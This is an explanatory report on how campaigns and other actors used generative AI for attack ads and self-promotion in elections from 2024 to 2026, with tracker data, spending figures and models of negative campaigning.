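# What shapes whether actors use generative AI to attack others or to present themselves

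## The kinds of political content made with generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Candidates, parties and their allies now use it in elections around the world. They use it for attacks, which are meant to lower the standing of another person or party with true or false material, and for self-presentation, which is meant to raise the standing of the actor who makes or authorises the content. Explanations of why an actor chooses one or the other mostly focus on the expected gain, voters' reactions, the risk of exposure, and the influence of laws, platform rules and professional norms.

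In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the Republican Party's campaign arm for Senate races, released an 85-second online ad in which a lifelike AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee in Texas, reads his old tweets about race, religion and transgender issues. The tweets were real, but Talarico never read them on camera. The NRSC also added self-admiring remarks between the tweets ("so true, so true"), and there is no evidence that Talarico made those remarks, according to *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* (Dale, 2026).

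The same month, Jesse Jackson Jr., who was running for a House seat in Illinois and later lost the Democratic primary, released a video endorsement from former congressman Bobby Rush, whose voice had been weakened by throat cancer. The Daily Signal's *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns* describes how Rush starts in his own voice before the video switches to an AI replica of how he sounded before the illness. Rush approved the replica, and CBS News' *Democratic Senate candidates engage in last forum* quotes a forensic analyst who praised the video's openness.

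### Tone, openness and falsity

Political content made with AI can vary independently in three ways: whether it attacks or promotes, whether an ordinary viewer can tell that AI made it, and whether it leaves the viewer believing something false. The impression that the Talarico ad is the dishonest use of AI and the Rush ad the honest one combines all three.

Whether viewers can tell that an ad is fabricated depends on its labels and its style, and clear labels often don't coincide with an obviously unreal style. *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (Axios, 2026) describes an ad for Burt Jones, a Republican candidate for governor of Georgia, that shows his opponent inflating a hot air balloon with his breath. This obviously did not happen, even without a notice. In Michigan, a group called Front Line Action ran an ad that placed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed in a fabricated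 family photo with a podcaster and four women in niqabs. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reports that the ad carried written and spoken AI notices, but the scene was plausible enough that viewers had to rely on them. The Talarico ad displayed the words "AI GENERATED" almost throughout, but in small, mostly faint type in a bottom corner. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale that he missed them on first viewing. The number of labelled ads is therefore not a reliable measure of how many make their use of AI clear to viewers.

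Falsity is harder to judge because an AI video can show a false scene or make a false claim. The Talarico ad shows an invented scene but uses mostly his own words. A year earlier, the campaign of Bill Spadea, a Republican candidate for governor of New Jersey, used an AI voice to speak statements that print reports had attributed to his primary opponent, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The NRSC described its own ad as a way to "visualize" Talarico reading his own words. Farid counters that watching a candidate say the words affects viewers differently from reading them, and that this can itself deceive.

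An obviously artificial video can still make a misleading claim. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, published an AI video of Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Few viewers would take it for real footage, but the lyrics suggest that he favours "changing the gender of all your offspring". Tuquero (2026), checking the ads for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that he had said in an interview that month that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. An AI notice on the video would not correct the misleading claim.

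### The two-by-two scheme

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India for *Generative Propaganda*, which sorts AI depictions of politicians by tone and openness and names each of the four combinations.

| | Viewers can tell that AI made it | Viewers cannot easily tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotes** | Soft fake: Indian influencers give Prime Minister Narendra Modi religious iconography or put him on a dancing rapper's body | Authorised fake ("auth fake"): an Indian campaign dubs its candidate's speech into another language |
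| **Attacks** | Satirical attack ("deep roast"): a face-swap puts two Indian opposition leaders into a Bollywood scene about failure | Deepfake: someone alters a US congressman's speech |

Creators sometimes made the use of AI obvious with a watermark or label. More often, it was obvious because the image looked cartoonish or too glossy to be a photograph.

The scheme usefully shows that political uses of AI go beyond forged attacks. But it accounts for falsity only in the deepfake cell, which Daepp and colleagues define as serious depictions of things that did not occur. This makes the other three cells look safer than they are.

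Hidden promotion includes invented endorsements as well as the "authorised fake", which assumes that the person shown has agreed and is usually illustrated by a fairly harmless example, a dubbed speech. On the day of Taiwan's 2024 election, hundreds of thousands of people saw an AI video of a former rival endorsing one of the candidates, according to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024). In India that April, videos of two film actors apparently endorsing a party led to police complaints, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Donald Trump shared a fabricated picture of Taylor Swift telling people to vote for him. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan could not establish whether AI or ordinary editing software produced the picture, though the difference would matter little to a fan who believed it.

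Consent does not settle the matter either. Axios reported that Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat who ran for the Senate in Texas, used AI to inflate the size of a crowd in one of her ads. Her campaign would not give Texas reporters a direct answer about it. Crockett presumably had no objection to her own ad, but it misled viewers who took the crowd for a real one. Consent can also be missing where nobody means any harm. A new group called Voice of the Electorate reported spending $41,000 on ads in which an AI version of Brad Cohen, a New Jersey mayor running for Congress, talks warmly about solving people's problems. Cohen's campaign said it knew nothing about the group, according to Fox's *AI-generated Brad Cohen stars in new PAC's ads*. The ads were promotional but unauthorised, with a small AI notice at the end, and do not fit neatly into the table.

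Attacks can be as open about their use of AI as soft fakes. During the 2026 Republican Senate primary in Texas, the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, posted an AI video of Senator John Cornyn dancing happily with Crockett. It ended with a disclaimer, and The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that stiff movements and faceless bystanders showed it was fake well before then. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes how Cornyn's campaign replied with an AI ad of Paxton driving a convertible with "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2", a reference to allegations of infidelity. Neither attack depended on voters believing the footage was real.

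### What counts as a deepfake

The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate videos made by swapping faces, and it is still mostly associated with deception. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) reviewed 826 peer-reviewed papers and found a stated or implied definition in 659. About 95% of those papers included deceptive uses and about 17% included non-deceptive ones, with some including both. A language model classified the papers, and humans checked cases where its reasoning and its answer conflicted, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall tendency.

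The word "deepfake" is often used broadly. Daepp and colleagues list authors who apply it to non-consensual images, to any believable AI depiction of people or events, to any use of AI to represent people, and to everything generative AI produces. They reserve it for hidden attacks. For elections, a more workable definition falls between these extremes and covers realistic AI content that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) makes a similar distinction, separating deepfakes from other AI visuals in its running list of US political ads. By this definition, the Talarico ad is a deepfake despite its label, and so is a video of an actor endorsing a party the actor never endorsed. Daepp and colleagues' definition would exclude the endorsement because it flatters someone rather than attacking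 them.

Counts of political deepfakes depend heavily on the definition used. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, ran an AI-image detector over posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit and reported that 5.9% of election-related images were deepfakes. Most of these were benign or unrelated to politics, and the harmful ones drew 0.1% of all views on X. Kapoor and Narayanan refer to "78 election deepfakes" in their title, but found no deceptive intent in 39 of them. Their source, a database compiled by the magazine *WIRED*, also included chatbots that gave voters wrong answers and one video that used a hired actor and no AI.

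Sources can classify the same recording differently. In February 2024 Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, issued a victory speech in an AI clone of his voice. Sloan (2024), in *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now*, treats it as Khan speaking to his supporters by unusual means. That fits his party's earlier practice, since a previous message carried a notice that it was an AI voice working from his notes, according to DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail*. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* lists the victory speech as a fake video, alongside the forged endorsement from Taiwan. Two trackers can therefore report very different numbers even if they agree on the facts of each video.

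### Who makes it

Political campaigns, now including very small ones, make content with generative AI. The Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, released three AI ads attacking the state's governor in February 2026, Reuters reported. In the United States, campaigns matter about as much as outside groups such as super PACs, which pay for political ads separately from the candidate they favour. The Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC aligned with Senate Republicans, ran a series of AI ads showing the Georgia Democrat Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments. The ads carried no AI notice.

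Influencers post under a real name or a lasting pseudonym and can make money from their following. Many of India's soft fakes of Modi came from them. Anonymous account networks, which Daepp and colleagues call troll groups, coordinate many accounts that nobody can tie to a person. Content farms build audiences on several platforms, then make money from advertising or by selling access to those audiences. Taiwanese interviewees mentioned states as actors, but Indian interviewees did not.

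The anonymous actors often have no interest in portraying a candidate, so much of their work falls outside the two-by-two scheme. They want to make one opinion look common or to bury another. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared this to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with so much traffic that real visitors cannot get in. AI helps by rewording one message hundreds of times so that the copies read like the views of separate people. Researchers call this "AIPasta", after the older habit of copying and pasting. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) classify the related practice of posting under invented identities as "sockpuppeting".

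The person who makes the content may be working for someone else. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. A consultant working for Dean Phillips, a rival Democrat, had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the audio. Campaigns can also hire influencers or pay content farms for posts.

### What AI changed

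Misleading political video long predates generative AI. A cheapfake is misleading media made by simple editing or a false caption, without AI. In 2024 someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. Someone else cut the "not" from a clip of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi saying that Modi would not win the election. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a US tally in which cheapfakes outnumbered AI-generated items seven to one that year. In Bangladesh the ratio was above twenty to one.

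They also estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, which was no more than a few hundred dollars for each of the 39 deceptive cases in their set. The Biden audio took the magician twenty minutes and one dollar to make, according to PolitiFact, but a voice impersonator would not have been expensive either. A saving of that size matters little to a national party but perhaps a good deal to a county committee or a teenager. Skill is no longer much of a barrier either, since most of the misuse that Marchal and colleagues collected from press reports up to early 2024 relied on easily available tools that require minimal expertise.

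The 2024 estimates probably understate what has happened since. Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Tuquero that scenes like the singing Talarico would once have required "a full movie studio", and that few candidates would have bothered for something viewers could spot as fake anyway. If so, generative AI saves the most on elaborate staged video, including openly artificial video, and much less on the simple forgeries that worried people before 2024. In the collection of political deepfakes that *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) draws on, video's share had already risen from 18.5% in 2018–2020 to 30.6% in 2024, though what researchers found and saved may differ from what circulated.

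Daepp and colleagues argue that AI added little realism, since cheapfakes could often look just as real. That was a fair reading of the elections they studied, in early 2024. It fits less well with an AI video of a candidate talking into the camera for more than a minute, which Farid called "hyper-realistic" apart from a slight mismatch between sound and picture. Conventional editing also needs footage that is already close to the lie. Gandhi had to have spoken the sentence before anyone could remove a word from it, whereas AI can invent the whole sentence. The campaign of Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican, had a synthetic Ossoff say of farmers, "I've only seen a farm on Instagram."

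Translation may be the most practical gain from generative AI, though debates about fakery tend to overlook it. Indian campaigns dubbed speeches into languages the candidate does not speak, and one consultant from northern India told Daepp and colleagues that he could now work anywhere in the country because his local staff ran their messages through ChatGPT. AI translation also helps people who run influence operations. Fact-checkers in Taiwan used to spot these operations by mistakes in converting mainland China's simplified characters into the traditional ones used on the island, but AI no longer makes many of those mistakes. Ethan Tu, who founded Taiwan AI Labs, grew suspicious of one set of accounts because they were arguing in fluent Chinese on a local forum and in fluent English with Americans at the same time, faster than he thought real Taiwanese users could.

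## How much of the content was hostile, from 2024 to 2026

*When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that most observers concluded after the 2024 US election that people had used AI more for open propaganda and satire than for deception. By June 2026, campaigns were using AI "almost exclusively" to attack opponents, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026).

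Both verdicts may be right, but neither is based on a count of attacks. The main datasets sort political AI content by whether someone meant to deceive, whom it shows, who paid for it, or whether software detects AI in it, but not by whether it attacks or promotes someone. They still narrow the answer, because it is fairly clear what each one tends to miss.

### The 2024 trackers

The best-known figure for 2024 comes from Kapoor and Narayanan, who classified the 78 cases in *WIRED*'s worldwide tracker and found that half were deceptive and half were not. They judged each case by its apparent intent, so parody and openly translated speeches counted as non-deceptive. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams using politicians' faces. Without them, the non-deceptive share is 39 of 74, or 53%.

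A satirical video that ridicules an opponent counts as non-deceptive, and the forged Taylor Swift endorsement that Trump shared counts as deceptive, so the non-deceptive half of the content was not necessarily the friendly half. Another count in the essay is closer to a measure of tone. In 22 cases candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning, and in 19 of those Kapoor and Narayanan judged that they wanted to improve their materials rather than mislead anyone. In one case, a California candidate with laryngitis typed messages at meet-and-greets and had a clone of his voice read them out. So perhaps a quarter of the 74 political cases were fairly innocent self-presentation. That estimate is loose, since some of the 19 may have criticised an opponent, and including forged endorsements would increase the promotional share.

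*A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) covers only the United States. It includes 231 political deepfakes that appeared on social media between May and December 2024, of which 169 were images, 38 were videos and 24 were audio clips. The researchers started with 414 items from an existing database of political deepfakes, fact-checkers and news alerts for the word "deepfake". They then dropped items that were outside the period or no longer online, and a few from unsuitable sites.

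Republicans appear in 51.5% of the deepfakes, Democrats in 35.5%, and both parties in the remaining 13%. The people who appear most often are Trump (111 deepfakes), Harris (79) and Elon Musk (38), who was not a candidate. Postiglione and colleagues recorded who appears in each deepfake, so a person they call "targeted" was not necessarily attacked. Trump himself posted many AI images during the campaign, most of them satirical, and a picture of him could come from a supporter or an opponent.

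The 231 deepfakes are also clustered in time, with 149 of them from six days between 14 and 20 August and none on the median day of the period. Postiglione and colleagues link the spikes to campaign events, and the August spike came just before Harris accepted the Democratic nomination. Whatever the cause, that week's images would largely determine the tone of the whole dataset, so even careful coding of the 231 items would not describe the campaign from May to December very well.

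Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected about 200 press-reported cases of generative AI misuse from a slightly earlier period, January 2023 to March 2024. The most common goal was influencing public opinion, at a little over a quarter of cases. The collection can't show what share of political content was hostile, because it included only cases that looked like misuse and covered fraud and harassment as well as politics. They did notice a grey area of political outreach and self-promotion that was not openly malicious.

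### Why the trackers lean towards scandal

These collections all depend on somebody noticing an item and thinking it worth reporting. Fact-checkers look for false claims, and journalists write about forgeries of famous people. They are rarely interested in dubbed speeches or leaflets drafted with a chatbot.

NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics tried to get around this by working with the American Association of Political Consultants, the trade body for campaign professionals, to ask the people who make the content for examples. Very few members submitted any, possibly because they knew that voters dislike AI in campaigns. Research assistants then looked through Meta's and Google's public archives of political ads for a small grey line that read "digitally created". They had to do this by hand because the platforms leave that label out of the data that researchers can download. The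 whole effort produced 71 examples.

Press-based trackers would probably have missed some of those 71, such as AI videos that county and state campaigns openly labelled and a voter pamphlet reportedly drafted with a language model. Others were hostile, including a political action committee's deepfake in an attack ad on X. Most other trackers were about as small. The German Marshall Fund listed 133 deepfakes from elections worldwide, and a team at Purdue University, which also collected posts by ordinary users, had just under 500 going back to 2017. Postiglione and colleagues drew part of their material from the Purdue list, so these counts are not independent of one another.

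Far more AI items circulated than the few hundred tracked cases, which are a tiny and unusual sample. Chen and colleagues, cited in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026), estimate that roughly 12% of the images in ordinary users' X posts about the 2024 presidential election were AI-generated.

The trackers favour scandals, and therefore deceptive cases, yet half the cases they collected in 2024 were not deceptive. The deceptive share of everything in circulation that year was therefore probably below half. There is one bias in the other direction, because Postiglione and colleagues had to drop 59 items that were no longer online, and platforms may have removed some of those for being harmful.

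### US campaign ads in 2026

The best source for the 2026 midterms is the Wesleyan Media Project's running list of ads that sponsors made or enhanced with AI. The project looks for ads that carry an AI notice, follows news reports, and has its own coders flag suspicious footage. Its spending estimates come from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising. The project published its first total in May and updated it in September. The press reports *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) and *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) describe the October count in more detail.

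| Total as of | Ads | Estimated spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads with an AI notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | not published | 48% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 31% |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 88% | 27% |

For the whole 2024 cycle the project had found less than $50,000.

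After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gave a final figure of $187 million, citing the journalism institute Poynter. He does not say who did the counting, but his claim that this was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total fits the Wesleyan baseline. He also reports that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, which fits the earlier figures less well. About 42 of the 220 ads in October came from other sponsors. Those 42 would be a tenth of the total only if the list had grown to about 420 ads in the last few weeks and every new ad was Republican. It seems more likely that 90% is the Republican share of spending, which was already 88%.

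The number of ads grew, but by somewhat less than the counts suggest. In May the project's coders had only just begun checking ads themselves, and most ads on the list had a notice or press coverage. By September the coders were adding ads that nobody had labelled or written about, so part of the jump from 33 ads to 164 comes from the project catching up with ads that had already run. The same change could explain much of the fall in the share of ads with a notice, which might otherwise suggest that campaigns became less open over the summer. A list that starts with labelled ads will show a falling share of them as soon as coders begin to find the others.

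Even so, AI ads were a small part of midterm ad spending. By late October, AdImpact put all political ad spending at more than $10 billion, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026). The $137 million is a little over 1% of that, and it includes the full cost of airing any ad with some AI in it. Rogelberg notes that the AI part can be anything from a stock shot of a handshake to a candidate's face.

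### The partisan split

The Republican share of the list is too large to be a counting artifact, and it grew. Based on the published shares, Republican sponsors account for well over nine-tenths of the spending that the project added between early September and mid-October. Republicans also spent more on advertising in general, but by a much smaller margin. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts pro-Republican spending in Senate races between 28 September and 11 October at $267 million and pro-Democratic spending at $196 million, a Republican share of 58%.

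Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that the gap comes from the parties' attitudes to the technology. Campaigns are slow to adopt new tools because they worry how their own voters will react, and Republican voters, whose leaders have praised the AI industry, are more likely to react neutrally or favourably. Consistent with this, more Republicans than Democrats reported using AI every day in a survey of political professionals that Greenwood describes.

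Different levels of enthusiasm for AI don't explain the partisan split well, because the gap nearly vanishes outside advertising. Gueorguieva and colleagues measured AI use in candidates' websites, emails and X posts from 2023 to 2025 and found Republicans only about 5% above Democrats. The advertising gap may have opened in 2026, after their data end. It may also reflect which AI ads Wesleyan's coders can recognise, since a Democratic campaign that uses AI only for background footage would rarely get onto the list. Outside groups may matter too, because Ridout says Republicans relied on them more than Democrats did in 2026, and candidates' own channels don't include those groups' content.

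The Republican share doesn't measure only attacks on Democrats, because several of the best-known AI ads came from Republican primaries. An ad against Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky who lost his primary in May, showed him in a three-way romance with the Democrats Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. In Maine, an ad showed a Republican candidate for governor holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

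### Were the 2026 ads mostly attacks?

The AI ads that people noticed were almost certainly mostly hostile, but the evidence for this is journalists' judgement. Wesleyan's published breakdowns cover party, state and labelling, but not tone. The Washington Examiner bases its description of the ads as "almost exclusively" hostile on a list of examples. In one, from the Republican runoff for lieutenant governor of Alabama, an AI raccoon claimed to be the opponent's pet and accused him of cheating in elections. The only promotional example on the list is Crockett's inflated crowd. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) similarly mentions more than half a dozen Republican ads aimed at Democrats.

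The New York Times observed that AI let Republicans place opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton (quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms*, 2026). The Massie and Maine ads and Paxton's video of Cornyn dancing with Crockett do the same. The pattern appears in enough races, with different sponsors, to make the press's impression of hostility believable.

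The impression still comes from a skewed sample, because news outlets are more likely to cover an AI ad that humiliates an opponent than one that puts a synthetic sunset behind the candidate. Wesleyan's list shares some of this skew because news reports are one of its sources. Michael Franz, another of the project's directors, said in May that the team could catch "the obvious deepfakes" but missed less obvious uses. Those uses are probably less hostile on average, because a campaign that wants to look trustworthy has good reason to keep its AI footage inconspicuous. So attacks may well make up most of the identified ads, and most of the spending on them, but a much smaller share of all ads that use AI.

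A high share of attacks would not by itself show that AI made campaigns nastier. In the 2024 presidential race, promotional spots made up nearly half of the pro-Harris ads on broadcast television, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Ridout said at the time that Trump's campaign was spending all its money talking about Harris. Hardly any of those ads used AI. The useful comparison is between AI ads and ordinary ads from the same sponsors in the same races, but none of the published 2026 figures allows it.

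Tone would be fairly easy to code, certainly easier than falsity. In Paxton's autumn ad against Talarico, an AI version of the Democrat rewrites the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary and creates six genders. Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated, while Dale Leal writes that it quotes remarks Talarico really made and moves them into an unbelievable setting. The two reporters differ on how much of the ad is false, but it is clearly an attack.

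### What candidates publish themselves

Most of what campaigns produce, including some of the AI attacks, does not run as paid advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project found that Paxton's campaign spent almost nothing on advertising for most of September 2026, apart from about $800,000 coordinated with the party. The campaign could still post its Talarico video on X without buying airtime.

Gueorguieva and colleagues come closest to measuring everyday use. They listed 12,977 candidates who ran for federal, state or mayoral office between 2023 and 2025, and gathered the candidates' websites, campaign emails and X posts where they could find them. They ran 29,996 text samples through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, and 104,562 images through an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. The text detector flagged 7.6% of the samples, and the image model flagged 6.1% of the images. X posts had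 the highest rate among the texts, at 8.2%, and emails had the lowest, at 3.7%.

The website text came from home pages, "about" pages and policy pages, where candidates mostly describe themselves and their plans. Gueorguieva and colleagues did not code tone, but most of this AI writing must be self-presentation, given where it appeared. It is too dull to be included in any tracker of election deepfakes.

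Challengers used more AI than incumbents. The study scores each campaign from 0 to 1 for how much of its content appears to come from AI, and incumbents averaged 0.014 less than challengers. That gap is tiny on the full scale, but it amounts to about 20% less AI content because all the scores are low. Candidates for open seats fell in between. Funding explains little of this difference. Campaigns at the 75th percentile of funding (about $238,000) scored only 4% higher than those at the 25th percentile (about $20,000), and the gap between challengers and incumbents did not vary significantly with funding or level of office. The study found little consistent evidence that state laws affected AI use.

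Candidates rarely disclosed their use of AI. One candidate website mentioned it, in a general sentence that did not identify the content. Two researchers checked 505 X posts with flagged images and found no notice from the candidate or the platform on any of them. Spending records were also of little help in identifying AI use. Only 129 candidates in the dataset had reported paying for AI tools, mostly for contacting voters or for logistics, and four had paid for tools that can make images or graphics. The detectors found no AI in the content of 48% of the 129, so either the tools did not shape what voters saw or the detectors missed it.

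The image figure is less certain than the text figure. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested the image model on 340 pictures that an earlier study had labelled, half of them as AI-made. The model missed AI pictures in 16.5% of the sample and wrongly flagged real ones in 5.2%. Since only half of the sample was real, it flagged about one real picture in ten. At that rate, it would wrongly flag more than 10,000 of 104,562 genuine photographs, but it flagged only about 6,400 of the candidates' images in total. Campaign photographs must therefore be easier to judge than the test pictures, and some of the earlier labels may have been wrong. Even so, many of the flagged images could be ordinary photographs. This possibility also weakens the finding about X posts, because nobody would put an AI notice on a real photograph.

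### Elections outside the United States

In 2024 the share of hostile content differed from country to country. Kapoor and Narayanan write that people in India used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading falsehoods. In Indonesia, AI's main effect was to soften the image of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, through likeable cartoon avatars. Postiglione and colleagues mention that deepfakes of the dead dictator Suharto also appeared there in support of a presidential candidate.

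There is little evidence that other countries have since turned to AI attacks as the United States did. The deepfakes that Livernoche and colleagues detected in Canada's 2025 election were mostly harmless, which suggests no such turn there, but they were images in social media posts, while the American shift came in video ads that campaigns and outside groups paid for. A similar study of ordinary posts in the United States might also have missed it. Many countries also ban or tightly restrict paid political advertising on television, so they would have no equivalent of Wesleyan's spending figures even if their parties had become just as hostile. So far the shift towards AI attacks has been found only in the United States, and it may be partly due to how American campaigns pay for advertising.

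### What can be compared across years

No plausible counting error would erase the rise in US spending on AI ads, but the 3,000-fold figure is less certain. Wesleyan described its AI tracking as "a new line of analysis" in May 2026, so the 2024 baseline probably does not come from equally thorough coding. Even if the project missed 99% of AI ad spending in 2024, the true total would have been around $5 million, and the October 2026 figure of $137 million would still be 27 times as much.

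Gueorguieva and colleagues applied the same detectors to every year, so their estimates of change over time are more trustworthy than their estimates for any single year. AI content rose significantly from 2024 to 2025 in races for the US House and state legislatures, and from 2023 to 2024 in mayoral races. But the years cover different places, because only a few states elect legislators in odd years and the 2025 US House races were special elections to fill vacant seats. The data also stop before the midterms, so they can't confirm the surge in AI advertising.

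The hostile share in 2024 can't be compared with the share in 2026. The 2024 trackers collected content from any maker, in some cases from anywhere in the world, while the 2026 list covers ads that American sponsors paid to air. The findings also answer different questions, since "half not deceptive" describes deception and "almost exclusively attack ads" describes hostility. Some of the apparent change from playful to hostile could come from moving attention from fans and influencers to professional campaigns, which were attacking each other on television long before they had AI. However, paid professional campaigns did go from being nearly absent from the AI counts in 2024 to being major users by 2026, and the ads that drew attention to them were mostly attacks.

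## How a campaign chooses between attacking and promoting itself

Most research on why campaigns attack each other predates generative AI. Political scientists use the term "negative campaigning" for criticising opponents instead of praising oneself. An attack can reduce support for an opponent, but it can also cause backlash, in which the attacker loses support. It also uses money and airtime that the campaign could have used to make its own candidate better known.

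### Who attacks whom

*Modeling Negative Campaigning* (Skaperdas and Grofman, 1995) models this trade-off mathematically. In a two-way race, each voter supports one of the candidates or is undecided. The candidates decide at the same time how to split their resources between promoting themselves and attacking their opponent, and each tries to maximize their margin over the other.

Promotion wins over only undecided voters, who split between the candidates according to how much each one promotes themselves. Each extra dollar of promotion wins fewer voters than the one before. Attacks have no direct effect on undecided voters, but they make some of the opponent's supporters undecided and, through backlash, some of the attacker's own. Because attacks alone win nobody over, a candidate who only attacked would leave these newly undecided voters for the opponent to win.

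Suppose the leader has 45% of voters, the trailing candidate has 35%, and 20% are undecided, and that an attack unsettles 4% of the target's supporters and 2% of the attacker's own. (The numbers are invented, and only the pattern comes from the model.) If the trailing candidate attacks, the leader loses 1.8 points and the attacker loses 0.7, so the gap closes by 1.1 points. If the leader runs the same attack, the trailing candidate loses 1.4 points and the leader loses 0.9, so the gap widens by only 0.5. The attack moves the gap about twice as much for the trailing candidate, who has more of the other side's voters to unsettle and fewer of their own to lose. Either candidate's promotion competes for the same 20%. The front-runner in the model therefore promotes itself more and attacks less than the opponent, though front-runners may still attack.

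Skaperdas and Grofman find that in a three-candidate race, nobody attacks the weaker of their two opponents, because the stronger one has more supporters whom an attack could turn away. Every attack is therefore made by the front-runner or aimed at the front-runner. They compare this to a three-way duel, in which the best shot can have poor odds of surviving because both opponents aim at him. They also find that a third candidate who is far behind, and can do little more than spoil the race for someone else, uses only self-promotion. This is probably because the candidate would have to compete with two stronger rivals for any voters an attack turned away.

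For a long time there was little good data on who attacks whom in campaigns. For *Electoral Campaign Attacks*, Nakaguma and Souza (2022) collected lawsuits from Brazil, where candidates can sue for a right of reply to slanderous, defamatory or false claims and a local judge must rule within 72 hours. The lawsuits cover almost the whole country in the 2012 and 2016 municipal elections and show who attacked whom in 10,461 races. In single-round elections the second-placed candidate attacked most, and in three-way races the front-runner was attacked most.

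That pattern could come from something else about leading candidates, such as their personalities or records. To address this, Nakaguma and Souza compared candidates who had narrowly come second in one election with candidates who had narrowly come third, because the two groups should otherwise be very similar. The narrow runners-up were about 2 percentage points more likely to be attacked at the next election. That is a 160% increase, which is so large because few candidates in either group faced an attack serious enough for a lawsuit.

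Lawsuits cover only attacks that were arguably illegal and that someone contested, and a candidate with a real chance of winning may be quicker to sue. But a fabricated video of an opponent probably resembles the attacks in these lawsuits more than an ordinary critical TV ad does.

In Nakaguma and Souza's own model, attacking has a fixed cost. When the cost is high, nobody attacks. When it is moderate, only the trailing candidate does, and when it is low, both do. The front-runner becomes more willing to attack after being attacked, because the race is now closer. Cheap AI video should move races towards both candidates attacking, but perhaps not very far, since the cost in the model includes any litigation that follows as well as the price of the ad.

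### A simple rule

The following rule puts the main considerations in one place. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the research literature. Promoting gains a campaign *p* points of support. Attacking gains

*d* − *q*(*b* + *L*)

where *d* is what the attacker gains from the damage to the target, *q* is the chance that people trace the attack to the campaign, *b* is the backlash if they do, and *L* is the legal or other penalty, also in points. Attacking is the better choice when *q* is below (*d* − *p*) / (*b* + *L*).

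Suppose a campaign gains *p* = 2 points by promoting itself and *d* = 4 points by attacking, but loses *b* = 3 points if the attack is exposed, which happens with probability *q*. With no further penalty, attacking gains 4 − 3*q* points on average, so it beats promoting only if *q* is below 2/3. A penalty of 1 point for exposure lowers that threshold to 1/2. If a third candidate gets half of the benefit of the attack, *d* falls to 2, and attacking can at best tie with promoting, when there is no chance of exposure.

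In ordinary campaigning, *q* is close to 1. Candidates for federal office in the United States, for example, have to appear in their ads and say they approve the message. With the numbers above, an open attack gains 1 point and promotion gains 2, so the campaign should promote. It should attack openly only if *d* is larger than the sum of *p*, *b* and *L*.

The value of *p* also changes during a campaign. Early promotion tells voters who the candidate is, and later promotion mostly repeats it. Once another round of promotion would gain less than 1 point, the open attack in the example becomes the better choice. Skaperdas and Grofman's model includes this diminishing return, which is one reason most campaigns mix promotion and attack.

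A weakness of the rule is that it counts only the attacker's own support. Suppose the leader has 42%, the attacker 35% and a third candidate 15%. If an attack takes 4 points from the leader and the other two candidates gain 2 each, the attacker's gap to the leader shrinks from 7 points to 1, leaving aside any backlash. If the attacker instead gained the same 2 points from undecided voters through promotion, the gap would be 5. So a second-placed candidate can have good reason to attack even when a third candidate also gains, provided the third candidate is too weak to win. When the third candidate is strong, their 2-point gain could threaten the attacker. In the Brazilian data, the top two candidates did attack each other less often when the third had more support.

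### What attacks cost the attacker

The broadest evidence on *d* and *b* is a 2007 meta-analysis, *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*. Lau, Sigelman and Rovner combined 294 findings from 111 studies and tried to include all relevant research completed by mid-2006.

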